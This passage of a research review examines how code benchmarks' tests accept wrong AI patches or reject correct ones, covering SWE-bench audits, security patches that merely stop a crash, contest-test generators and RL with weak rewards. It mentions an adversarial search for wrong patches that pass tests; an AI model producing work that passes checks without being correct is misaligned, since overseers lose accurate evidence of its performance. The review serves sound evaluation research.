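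Yu, Cao and colleagues first give GPT-5 the issue, the gold patch and the original tests, and ask it to write a broader set. Because a model that sees the gold patch may write tests that require incidental details of that patch, GPT-5 then reviews its tests for such requirements and loosens them. In one Astropy task, its first test required the exact wording of an error message. The revised test checked only for key words and the names of the expected and actual columns.

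*SWE-ABS* next uses program slicing to find the code that a change could affect. One line depends on another if it uses a value that the other line sets, or if the other line decides whether it runs. *SWE-ABS* starts from the lines changed by the gold patch and follows these dependencies in both directions, staying within the same function or class. A coverage tool then lists the relevant lines that the new tests never run, and GPT-5 writes tests for them.

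To find semantic blind spots, which a coverage tool can't detect, GPT-5 writes up to two mutants per task, which are deliberately faulty patches that still pass the existing tests. It has to explain why each mutant is wrong, then add a test that the gold patch passes and the mutant fails. In another Astropy task, a file reader had to ignore case, including in the word `NO`, which marks missing data. The gold patch accepts any mix of upper and lower case. A mutant accepted `NO` and `no`, the only forms in the tests, but not `No`.

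Some mutants are harmless because they behave like the gold patch. One for Matplotlib differed from it only in a missing comment. A majority vote of three AI judgments determines which mutants are harmless and which are unrelated to the issue, and the unrelated ones are removed. If a harmless mutant fails the new tests, the tests are too strict, and GPT-5 loosens them. The researchers labelled 100 mutants by hand and agreed with the AI labels on 98% of them.

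A task counts as strengthened if at least one patch that passed the original tests fails the new ones. GPT-5's initial tests produced most of the effect, strengthening 190 tasks and lowering the average score by 10.34 points. Tests for uncovered lines raised these totals only to 198 tasks and 11.30 points, and the mutants raised them to 251 tasks and 14.56 points.

### What the strengthened tests reject

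Yu, Cao and colleagues ran the final tests on patches from the 30 highest-ranked submissions to SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. These tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 patches that the benchmark had accepted.

Thirty systems attempted 500 tasks each, for a total of 15,000 attempts, of which 11,041 (73.6%) originally passed. Re-testing rejected 2,184 of those patches, which is 19.78% of the patches that had passed and 14.56% of all attempts. The average score therefore falls by 14.56 percentage points, from 73.6% to about 59%. This lower score does not account for correct patches that may have failed the original tests, because the researchers did not re-examine the failures.

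UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, or just under 1%, which lowers the average score by 0.70 points. The rejections affected 10 tasks, compared with the 26 that Yu, Zhu and colleagues had reported for an earlier set of submissions. Newer systems may have stopped making some of the older mistakes. But the other tests rejected about twenty times as many of these same patches, and that difference comes entirely from the tests. A low rejection rate can therefore simply mean that the extra tests are weak too.

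#### Stronger and weaker models

Yu, Cao and colleagues also re-graded 29 models that could use only a command line, which makes them easier to compare. The last column of the table below estimates f, the share of wrong patches that pass the original tests. A patch counts as wrong if it fails either the original tests or the new ones.

| Model | Original score | New score | Share of passes rejected | Approximate f |
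|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.0% | 5.6% | 30% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 28% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 40.8% | 24% | 22% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.4% | 58.0% | 22% | 39% |

For Claude 4.5 Opus, 42% of all attempts count as wrong, including 16.4% that had originally passed. This puts f, the share of wrong attempts that originally passed, at 39%. Across models, the share of passes that the new tests reject changes little, but f rises steeply. Iyengar found the same rise for short functions. These estimates of f are too high if many of the rejected patches were correct.

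#### Changes in rank

TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code led the original ranking with 78.8%. After re-testing, it fell to 62.2% and fifth place, and Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with 65.4%. The largest moves were 11 places, with Bloop rising from 25th to 14th and an earlier version of TRAE falling from 7th to 18th.

All 30 systems changed rank, but their original scores ran only from 70.4% to 78.8%, with several ties, so a few patches could move a system several places. Fourteen systems moved by only one or two places. UTBoost's 105 rejections were enough to change 24 positions.

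A rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones, is more informative. Yu, Cao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between the original and new rankings, although an appendix gives 0.79. Applying their formula to the ranks in their full table gives 0.83, so of the two reported figures, 0.82 is probably the right one. The new tests preserve much of the original order but leave doubt about which of two closely ranked systems is better.

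#### SWE-Bench Pro

Harder tasks can also have weak tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues applied the method to 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, using patches from 13 systems. They strengthened the tests for 97 (64.7%), and the average score fell by 16.46 points. The new tests exposed a wrong patch in 49 of 65 Python tasks, 30 of 48 Go tasks, 16 of 26 JavaScript tasks and 2 of 11 TypeScript tasks.

These figures are not directly comparable with those for Verified. The researchers sampled only tasks that at least one system had passed, while the 500 tasks in Verified may include some that no system solved. Re-testing can only reject patches that had passed, so leaving out tasks with no passing patch raises both the share of strengthened tasks and the average drop. The result shows weak tests are common in SWE-Bench Pro, but not that they are more common than in Verified.

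#### Types of error

The researchers sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error, but their March 2026 preprint gives different results from the slides that Yu, Cao and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

| Type of error | Preprint | ICML slides |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 47% | 46% |
| Incomplete fix | 35% | 29% |
| Wrong data type | 7% | 13% |
| Mishandled boundary case, including off-by-one errors | 7% | 12% |
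| Other | 4% | Not listed |

In both versions, at least three quarters of the patches either used the wrong logic or fixed only part of the problem. The smaller categories are less certain, because people evidently disagreed about how to classify some errors. The slides give a kappa of 0.67. Kappa measures agreement between two people, corrected for chance, and equals 1 when they agree perfectly.

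Bloop's patch for a SymPy task is an example of an incomplete fix. SymPy has a class for permutations, and programmers can define specialised versions of it. The old code often returned an ordinary permutation when it should have returned a specialised one. The patch corrected part of the main function that creates permutations but left other internal functions unchanged, so some operations still returned the wrong kind.

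### Security patches that only stop the crash

Some security benchmarks use a weaker verifier than SWE-bench. They supply a proof of concept, which is an input that makes the program crash, and check whether the patched program still crashes. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the 300 tasks in SEC-bench, one such benchmark, but warns that a passing patch may merely suppress the crash or break other functions.

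In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) measured how often incorrect patches pass benchmark tests. They collected 112 past security bugs from 84 projects written in C or C++, Go and Rust, along with the tests that maintainers had added with each real fix. With each AI patch applied, the program had to build, survive ten runs of the crash input, and pass both the project's existing tests and the maintainers' new ones.

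| Model | Stopped the crash (of 112) | Stopped it and passed the new tests | Crash-stopping patches that failed the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 87 | 49 | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 | 54 | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 | 68 | 32.7% |

The existing tests caught few of these failures, since about 95% of patches from each model passed them. Le and colleagues illustrate the problem with PHP's `range()` function, which produces a list of values between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed because the code treated both endpoints as text when neither was. The maintainers corrected the faulty check. A more defensive patch would raise an error whenever either endpoint was not text. It would also stop the crash and pass the existing tests, but it would block `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP should accept by converting `'0'` to a number. Only the maintainers' new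 test distinguishes the two patches.

Showing a model the verifier's input can widen the gap between stopping a crash and passing the maintainers' tests. When Claude Sonnet 4.0 could read the crash-triggering code for the 62 Go bugs, the number of crashes it stopped rose from 43 to 59, but the number of patches that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 26 to 30.

The study measures how many incorrect patches a weaker verifier accepts, and its rates do not apply to SWE-bench. The maintainers' tests are the same kind as SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests, so a benchmark built like SWE-bench would already have rejected these patches. Some patches that pass the maintainers' tests may still be wrong. The sample is also small, with one run per model, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.7 runs from about 24% to 42%.

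A good patch can also fail the maintainers' tests. Yu, Shi and colleagues point out in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) that such tests also encode details such as the best strategy for the fix. Le and colleagues found a purely technical cause of false rejections. In Fiber, a web framework, an agent wrote a correct fix and updated a test file that the maintainers had also changed. The grading program could not add the maintainers' version, so it recorded a failure without running the test. Clashes like this affected about 32% of cases in one full run. Le and colleagues now restore the original test files before grading.

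### Is a rejected patch a wrong patch?

A rejected patch behaves differently from the gold patch in at least one case, but that is not always an error under the issue standard. Some rejected patches are plainly wrong. One made Sphinx, a documentation generator, print the Python expression `A[()]` as `A[]`, which is invalid syntax. Other rejections are much more debatable, such as those of the 25 Django patches that did not convert the password to text.

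*SWE-ABS* calls all 2,184 rejected patches "semantically incorrect", which goes further than its evidence. Yu, Cao and colleagues define an incorrect patch as one that fails the new tests, and acknowledge in an appendix that this assumes the tests do not require patches to copy details of the gold patch. The new tests for 53 tasks originally did require this. In one of those tasks, pytest crashed when displaying a value made of raw bytes. The gold patch fixed the crash and also shortened the displayed value to 42 characters, a limit the issue did not require. A generated test failed any patch that displayed more than 42 characters.

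Without the new tests for those 53 tasks, the method strengthens 206 tasks and lowers the average score by 11.22 points. After the researchers corrected the tests, 45 of the 53 tasks still have at least one rejected patch. They average 11 rejections each, compared with 8 for the other strengthened tasks, so some of the corrected tests may still be too strict.

Yu, Cao and colleagues call the share of tasks affected, 53 of 500 (10.6%), their false-negative rate, but it doesn't measure how many correct patches the tests reject. Their review of 100 rejected patches doesn't measure this either, because they assigned each patch a type of error and had no category for patches rejected unfairly.

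As a rough estimate, if the 2,184 rejected patches divided the same way as the 77 that Wang and colleagues sorted by hand, about 620 would be certainly incorrect, or 6% of the 11,041 passing patches. Adding the undecided ones would raise the share to 19%. The 6% is probably too low for *SWE-ABS*, because its tests were loosened over several rounds and PatchDiff's were not. The 19.78% is best read as the share of passing patches that need a closer look, many of which are wrong.

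Passing the extra tests is also weak evidence that a patch is correct. In the comparison, 99% of the patches passed UTBoost's tests, including at least 2,079 that failed the tests from *SWE-ABS*.

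## Tests in programming-contest and short-function datasets

Researchers can more easily establish that a rejected program is wrong when the task comes from a programming contest. A contest problem specifies the allowed inputs, the required output and the time limit. The solution is a standalone program, so it has no existing behaviour to preserve. Contest websites such as Codeforces and AtCoder also run a judge, a server that grades submissions on the organisers' tests. Researchers can check a dataset's tests against the judge's verdicts, often using programs that people submitted years ago.

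Datasets still need their own tests because the judge's tests are often unavailable. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) note in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* that Codeforces truncates tests longer than about 400 characters. Anyone who copies the complete visible tests therefore gets mostly small inputs.

Each short function in HumanEval and MBPP has a reference solution but no judge. Mistakes in that solution or in the added tests can make a correct program look wrong. This is partly why Zhang could confirm fewer than half of the suspected false passes on MBPP.

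### EvalPlus

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that adds tests to short-function benchmarks. A language model proposes test inputs, and EvalPlus produces more by making many small changes to them. The extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP, called HumanEval+ and MBPP+, have 80 and 35 times as many tests as the originals, according to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024). *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, reports that HumanEval+ lowered pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes, by 13.6–15.3% on average.

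Most of the added tests were redundant. EvalPlus also includes a version of HumanEval+ that is 47 times smaller and about as effective at catching incorrect code. A few well-chosen inputs can evidently replace many others, so the number of tests is a poor measure of their strength.

### The 60% and 46% figures

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) states that 60% of the programs that pass the APPS tests are wrong, and that 46% of those that pass the CodeContests tests are correct but too slow. Both figures come from a small manual check in the AlphaCode paper. Li and colleagues had a 1-billion-parameter model write many programs for each problem, then randomly chose 50 problems that the model had apparently solved and examined one passing program for each.

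| Tests | Average tests per problem | Programs sampled per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 10,000 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 200 | 30% | Not applicable |
| CodeContests, before improvements | 12 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, as released | 204 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% |

All of these percentages are shares of passing programs that are wrong (D), but they count different faults. The 60% for APPS covers only programs that give wrong answers. The 46% for CodeContests combines the 4% that give wrong answers with the 42% that are correct but too slow. He and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the share that are too slow, and their poster at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, repeats the mistake.

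With only 50 programs per dataset, the 95% interval is 46% to 72% for APPS and 1% to 14% for wrong answers on CodeContests. The rates also come from a weak model that made thousands of attempts. A problem it solved once in 10,000 tries counted as much as an easy one. Stroebl and colleagues later showed that repeated attempts raise D. The 60% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a current model's first passing solution on APPS is wrong.

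The improvement in CodeContests came from two changes. Li and colleagues made new tests by altering existing inputs, for example by changing numbers or swapping characters, and kept a new input only if 30 correct programs gave the same output. They also removed problems with fewer than five hidden or generated tests, and problems whose tests all had the same expected output.

They applied this filter only to the validation and test problems, and measured the 4% on the validation problems. The 13,328 training problems have 79 generated tests on average, compared with 190 for the validation problems. The false-pass rate could be considerably higher on the training problems, which matter most for reinforcement learning.

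### Correct but too slow

Contest problems set time limits, so a program that runs too long fails even if its answers are right. Because GitHub issues seldom set time limits, only the figures for wrong answers are comparable with the false-pass rates for SWE-bench.

A problem from AtCoder shows how a slow program can pass. Given a row of up to 100,000 squares, each with a height, the task is to find the most moves you can make by starting on any square and moving right while the next square is no higher. An efficient program goes through the row once. A program by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a mid-sized open model, instead tried every starting square and counted the moves from each.

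The tests in TACO, a dataset of about 25,000 contest problems, were too small to catch a slow program that starts at each square in a row and moves along until the next square is higher. On short rows, the program takes about as long as a fast one. Long rows of random heights don't reveal the problem either, because most walks end after a move or two, and the program needs fewer than 200,000 comparisons for 100,000 squares. But if every square is lower than the one before, each walk continues to the end of the row and the program needs about 5 billion comparisons.

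A coverage tool would not help catch a slow program, because the program can run every line on a small input. Changing the values in a short input usually produces another short input, which probably explains why so many slow programs still passed after Li and colleagues added tests this way.

### How HardTestGen builds and checks tests

He and colleagues designed HardTestGen to produce large and unusual inputs. It uses GPT-4o, which receives the problem statement and a correct program, and it generates inputs in four ways:

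- GPT-4o writes 10 small inputs directly.
- GPT-4o writes a program that generates random inputs within the allowed ranges, and HardTestGen runs it 20 times.
- If the answers fall into categories, such as "yes" and "no", GPT-4o instead writes a separate generator for each category. Otherwise nearly every random input might have the answer "no", and a program that always printed "no" could pass.
- GPT-4o describes flawed approaches to the problem and writes generators for inputs that would defeat them. The row of falling heights came from one of these.

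Another program written by GPT-4o removes inputs that break the problem's rules. HardTestGen then runs up to eight human-written solutions on the remaining inputs. If two solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs, their shared outputs become the expected answers. About a quarter of the problems allow more than one correct output, so for these GPT-4o also writes a checker, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable.

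He et al. produced tests for 26,600 of 32,500 problems, at an average of $0.23 each. On 6.6% of the problems, the method failed because all the supposedly correct solutions were wrong. Some of these solutions came from TACO, whose weak tests had accepted them. Wrong solutions that pass weak tests can therefore end up among the reference solutions that researchers use to build stronger tests.

To evaluate the HardTests dataset, He and colleagues sampled 10 programs from each of three models for each of 1,253 problems. They also took 10 human submissions for each of 800 Codeforces problems. They compared the verdicts of the TACO, CodeContests and HardTests tests with official verdicts from AtCoder's own tests or the Codeforces judge, which count programs that are too slow as wrong. Precision is the share of passing programs that are correct, or 1 − D, and recall is the share of correct programs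 that pass, or s.

The next table converts precision to D. The problems range from level 1, for beginners, to level 7, comparable to problems in national olympiads.

| Programs by | Tests | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | TACO | 4% | 24% | 46% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | HardTests | 5% | 5% | 29% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | TACO | 0.2% | 3% | 9% | 37% |
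| GPT-4o | HardTests | 1% | 3% | 6% | 18% |
| Human contestants | TACO | 4% | 9% | 24% | 38% |
| Human contestants | HardTests | 7% | 15% | 26% | 36% |

HardTests reports a gain of 11.22 percentage points in precision as its main result. This number matches the average over both comparison datasets and all four groups of programs, including human-written programs, although the abstract describes it as a gain on model-written code. For the three models alone, the average gain is about 15 points. On human-written programs, HardTests had slightly lower average precision than TACO, 79.1% against 81.5%.

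He et al. suggest that HardTests helps most with weaker programmers because they more often write programs that are correct but inefficient. Among wrong programs, 30.0% of those written by models and 14.9% of those written by humans failed because they exceeded the time limit. In a smaller comparison of 163 programs, HardTestGen's tests caught all 36 slow ones, while tests from SymPrompt, a method that aims for high coverage, caught none.

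Time limits can also cause tests to reject correct programs. In that comparison, HardTestGen rejected a correct program because the time limit was too short for the computer that ran the test.

### Why weak tests matter more on hard problems

Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs that pass TACO's tests, the share that are incorrect rises from 4% on the easiest problems to 82% on the hardest. The tests may be weaker for hard problems, which often need unusual or very large test inputs. But the share would rise even if the tests were equally strict at every level, because the model is right less often on hard problems.

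Tests that are good enough for easy problems can be nearly useless for hard ones, where more of a model's programs are wrong. If the tests accept 90% of correct programs and the model is right 80% of the time, they can accept up to 40% of its wrong programs and still keep D, the share of accepted programs that are wrong, at 10%. If the model is right 2% of the time, they can accept only about 0.2% of its wrong programs for the same D.

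GPT-4o's results support this explanation. On the hardest problems, 37% of its programs that passed the same TACO tests were wrong, compared with 82% for the smaller model.

TACO's worst result, in an appendix that separates the two contest sites, was a precision of 9.82% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on Codeforces problems of level 4 and above. Just over 90% of the programs that passed were therefore wrong. However, He et al. submitted to the judge only 5% of the Codeforces programs on which the three sets of tests agreed and 50% of those on which they disagreed. Without suitable weighting, this would give the disputed programs too much influence on the result, and the description of the method doesn't mention weighting.

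The AtCoder result avoids this problem because every program ran on the official tests, and 74% of the passing programs were wrong. That estimate is also rough, since the published percentages could come from as few as 50 passing programs, 13 of them correct. False passes clearly outnumbered correct solutions on both sites, but the 90% figure applies to a weak model on hard problems and does not describe TACO as a whole.

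### Measuring the wrong-acceptance rate

Researchers can also measure the wrong-acceptance rate, f, with contest submissions, because the judge has already identified many wrong programs. *AetherCode* (2025) defines the true negative rate as the share of incorrect solutions that the tests reject, so f is 100% minus that rate.

*CodeContests+* (2025) used this measure to evaluate new test cases for CodeContests. It sampled up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions per problem and kept the 10,166 problems that had at least 10 of each. The new tests were consistently more accurate than the originals. *CodeContests-O* (2026) reports true negative rates that imply an f of about 18% for the original CodeContests tests, 11% for an enlarged version of the CodeContests+ tests and 9% for its own tests.

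Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared more datasets in *CodeHacker*, using C++ submissions for 2,000 problems. They ran the 1,000 problems that need a custom checker separately from the 1,000 that don't.

| Tests | f, ordinary problems | f, problems with a custom checker |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 24% | 22% |
| HardTests | 21% | 25% |
| TACO | 16% | 15% |
| CodeContests+ | 14% | 16% |
| CodeContests+ with CodeHacker's tests | 4% | 4% |

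HardTests does worse than TACO here, where Shi and colleagues used contestants' programs. TACO also had the higher average precision on human programs in the earlier study by He and colleagues, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. HardTests seems to be stronger mainly on programs written by language models. A dataset's f therefore depends on who wrote the wrong programs, as it did when Iyengar compared models on HumanEval.

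CodeHacker generates tests for individual programs. An AI agent reads a submission that passed a dataset's tests but failed the official ones, then looks for an input that exposes the fault. The input must follow the problem's rules, and the reference solution must handle it correctly. The best model, DeepSeek V3.2, succeeded on 65% of the submissions, but only 24% with its reasoning mode off.

The 4% in the last row is probably too low for new programs, because Shi and colleagues generated the tests from wrong submissions in the same collection and appear to have measured f on those submissions too. New programs may be wrong in ways these tests miss, just as GenProg found new wrong patches after Qi and colleagues had added tests for all the old ones.

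Checkers are another source of error. When Shi and colleagues corrected the checkers for problems that needed them, the share of wrong programs rejected rose from 82.1% to 84.0%, and the share of correct programs accepted rose from 95.5% to 96.6%. Repairing a checker can reduce both false passes and false rejections, whereas stricter tests usually reduce false passes at the risk of increasing false rejections.

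The stronger tests lowered models' scores only slightly. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, and Qwen3-32B without reasoning fell from 51.0% to 47.5%. If every newly rejected program was wrong, D (the share of passing programs that are wrong) was about 2% for DeepSeek and 7% for Qwen. These rates are compatible with an f (the share of wrong programs that pass) of 14–16% for human submissions, because a model that is usually right has few wrong programs that could pass.

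*Themis* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) evaluated its generated tests on deliberately wrong programs written by language models. It reports that the tests caught 93% of these programs, more than the original TACO tests did. About 4,000 problems in the paper's version of TACO had five tests or fewer. Because the errors were deliberate, f may not be 7% for a model trying to solve the problems.

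#### Problems without a known solution

Many training problems now come from language models and have no trusted solution. For these, He and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a slow program that tries every possibility, since such a program is easier to get right than an efficient one. They used it to calculate answers for small inputs and added one very large input to catch slow programs. On 165 AtCoder problems with 50 sample solutions each, the resulting tests accepted 17.7% of wrong programs, compared with 32.5% for tests from AceCoder, a method in which a model writes the inputs and answers together. Both methods rejected fewer than 3% of correct programs.

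### Training on HardTests

He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, in two ways and measured the results on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench. In the first, they fine-tuned the model on its own programs, one for each of 4,989 problems. In the second, they trained it by reinforcement learning on about 5,000 problems, using either TACO's tests or HardTests to determine the reward.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
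|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Fine-tuning on programs that failed HardTests | 34.0% | 54.9% |
| Fine-tuning on randomly chosen programs | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuning on programs that passed HardTests | 36.0% | 60.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

In the fine-tuning experiment, which used a method often called rejection sampling, training on passing programs worked better than training on failing ones, but all three training sets lowered pass@1. He et al. sorted the programs only with HardTests, so the experiment can't show how much harm the extra false passes from weaker tests would do.

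In the reinforcement-learning experiment, training with HardTests gave a pass@10 that was 7.6 points higher than training with TACO's tests, equivalent to eight of the 105 problems, and a pass@1 that was 2.5 points higher. TACO's tests lowered pass@1 by 1.5 points and raised pass@10 by 1 point, which is only weak support for the poster's conclusion that "bad rewards are worse than no RL". With one reported run for each set of tests, differences this small could be due to chance.

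Even the larger difference may come from the rejection of correct programs rather than from false passes. TACO's tests accepted only 75–79% of the three models' correct programs, while HardTests accepted 92–96%. TACO has no custom checkers, so it can reject a correct answer for having more decimal places than the expected one. The model trained on TACO was therefore probably denied rewards for some correct programs and given rewards for some wrong ones, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

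## Expert audits, and tests that reject correct patches

TACO's tests rejected up to a quarter of correct programs. Tests for software repairs also reject correct patches, and experts who audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro reported far more false rejections than false passes. Some writers have since cited the audit results as if they measured false passes.

### How reviewers audit a task

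A reviewer starts by comparing the tests with the text the model received. If a test requires something the text doesn't mention, the reviewer studies the gold patch and the surrounding code to decide whether a competent developer could have inferred it. Models' attempts are also useful because they are real alternatives to the gold patch. An attempt that does what the text asks but fails suggests that the tests are too strict, and one that passes despite leaving out something the text asks for shows that they are too weak.

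OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, sorts faulty tasks into four categories.

| Fault | What is wrong | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require details of the code that the text doesn't mention | Correct patches fail |
| Underspecified prompt | The text omits a requirement that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer | Correct patches fail |
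| Misleading prompt | The text points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Patches that follow the text fail |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests don't fully check the requested feature | Incomplete patches pass |

Normally only low coverage lets incorrect patches pass, but a contradiction can too when the tests themselves are wrong. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task from flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. The developers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the benchmark took its tests from that version. The tests therefore reject a correct patch and accept one that repeats the developers' mistake.

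In an earlier audit, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) used "narrow" for overly strict tests and "wide" for tests that enforce requirements missing from the issue text. Both kinds reject correct patches, so "wide" does not mean lenient here.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), three developers rated each of 1,699 tasks in the benchmark's original screening. They used a scale from 0 to 3 to rate how vague the issue was and whether the fail-to-pass tests could reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 from any developer on either question removed the task. The developers did not rate tasks for weak tests, which they could mention only in a free-text field for other major problems. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for unfair tests and 38.3% for vague descriptions, and the screening removed 68.3% in all.

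### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It selected the 138 tasks, out of 500, that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

The reviewers found material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). Of all 138 tasks, 49 (35.5%) had overly strict tests, 26 (18.8%) had tests of unmentioned functionality, and 7 (5.1%) had miscellaneous problems.

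One task with strict tests comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user filed an issue asking for Pylint's diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what type of value a variable holds. The developer who made the change added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, but the issue doesn't mention that name. A patch that draws the diagrams correctly without a function of that name fails before any test runs, because the import raises an error.

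One SymPy task tests for functionality that its description doesn't mention. The gold patch fixed three separate issues with a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic, and the tests cover all three, but the model receives the text of only one. OpenAI reports that models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

#### Why 59.4% is not a false-pass rate

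At least 75 of the 82 faulty tasks have tests that reject correct patches. OpenAI did not report how many tests accept incorrect ones, and in its breakdown only the seven miscellaneous tasks could include such tests. The reviewers also did not count patches, so the figure can't be the share of incorrect patches that pass or the share of passing patches that are incorrect.

The audited tasks don't represent the whole benchmark, because they were chosen from tasks that a model often failed, and strict tests make tasks harder to pass. The audit found faults in 82 of the 138 tasks that the reviewers read. That is 16.4% of all 500 tasks, but the audit gives no estimate for the 362 they didn't read. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two AI judges to look for overly strict tests in all 500. The judges flagged 23% of the tasks overall, but 85% of those that none of the 30 highest-ranked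 systems resolved and only 5% of those that at least 90% of the systems resolved.

Several published summaries nevertheless misreport the finding as evidence that the tests accept incorrect patches. CodeSOTA's *SWE-Bench Explained* states that 59.4% of the hardest tasks had tests that "wouldn't actually catch the intended bug", and cites weak tests as one reason scores are 5 to 15 points too high. Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified* takes the figure to mean both that correct fixes fail and that wrong fixes pass. The faults OpenAI found would, on their own, make scores too low.

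Strict tests lower some models' scores more than others'. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from Django, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A model that has memorized a project's history can therefore pass tests that reject an equally good patch from a model that hasn't. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) makes the more general point that a restrictive verifier can reward resemblance to an undisclosed reference solution.

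### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Five months later it withdrew that recommendation, after auditing SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks and estimating that about 30% were broken.

An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts at them. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents explored the codebase, ran tests and studied how models had failed. They repeated this several times before a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers judged each task from its text, tests and gold patch before consulting the filter's analysis.

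| Review of the 286 flagged tasks | Judged broken | Low coverage as the main fault |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents and a researcher | 200 (27.4% of the benchmark) | 4.1% of the benchmark, about 30 tasks |
| Five engineers per task | 249 (34.1%) | 9.4%, about 69 tasks |

Of all the faults, the reviews differed most on low coverage. The engineers also more often assigned several categories to one task, so some tasks with another main fault probably have weak tests too.

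In one of the broken tasks, a program has to print the entries of a table of contents. The instructions specify the spacing and give examples that start with one space, but the tests require two, so a patch that follows the examples exactly fails.

Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published neither audit's labels for individual tasks. Outsiders therefore can't check which tasks the reviewers judged broken.

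#### What failed attempts can't reveal

The 4.1% and 9.4% probably understate how many tasks have weak tests, because engineers reviewed only the tasks that a filter flagged and none of the 445 it left unflagged. The filter used records of failed attempts, which can reveal a false rejection because the patch looks reasonable and the log shows which test it failed. But a false pass is recorded as a success, so if every model passes a task, there is no failure to investigate, whether the task is easy or its tests accept almost anything. The filter also used the instructions and tests, so it could flag some weak tests without a failed attempt.

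*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* gives some evidence that this matters. The post reports an audit, done with Claude, of 100 tasks chosen at random rather than for their failures, and lists lenient tests among the most common problems. One task asks for a change to NodeBB, which is web forum software, to let invited people register without an email address. Both of its tests still supply an email address. The post relies heavily on Claude's judgment, so it is better evidence that such tasks exist than of how common they are.

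The problem gets worse as models improve. Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the 642 repaired tasks of *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, so it fails about four, and any false passes are among the other 638 or so.

### Other audits of SWE-Bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* reviewed all 731 tasks and repaired or removed 480 of them. Of these, 247 had faults in the grading program or its environment, such as running a project's whole test suite when only one part mattered. Another 141 had tests that required something the instructions didn't state. Tests were insufficient in 34 tasks, or 4.7% of the benchmark, close to the 4.1% from OpenAI's agents.

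Some of the 34 tasks have tests that check incidental details instead of behaviour, so not all of them necessarily let incorrect patches pass. A task from flipt clearly does. It asks for a cache, which stores data for quick reuse, but its tests cover only error cases. A patch passes even if its function for storing data does nothing and its function for retrieving data always reports failure.

Part of this audit again relied on failed runs. An AI judge examined those from four combinations of model and agent software, and flagged a task when the tests had rejected a patch that fitted a reasonable reading of the instructions. In a separate check, an AI agent compared the instructions with the tests and gold patch, without running anything, and looked for changed behaviour that no test exercised. The engineers removed most of the tasks with insufficient tests because they had decided not to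 write new tests.

Even after this work, Rajan's attacker found a wrong patch that passed the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. On the original benchmark, the strengthened tests from Yu and colleagues rejected at least one previously accepted patch on 97 of 150 tasks. Some of those patches may be valid, but both results suggest that reading a task reveals only the most obvious weak tests. A careful reader can spot a strict test when it contains a name or message missing from the instructions, as it often does. To notice that a weak test lacks an input, the reader has to think of the mistake that input would expose, such as mishandling a numeric password in the Django task.

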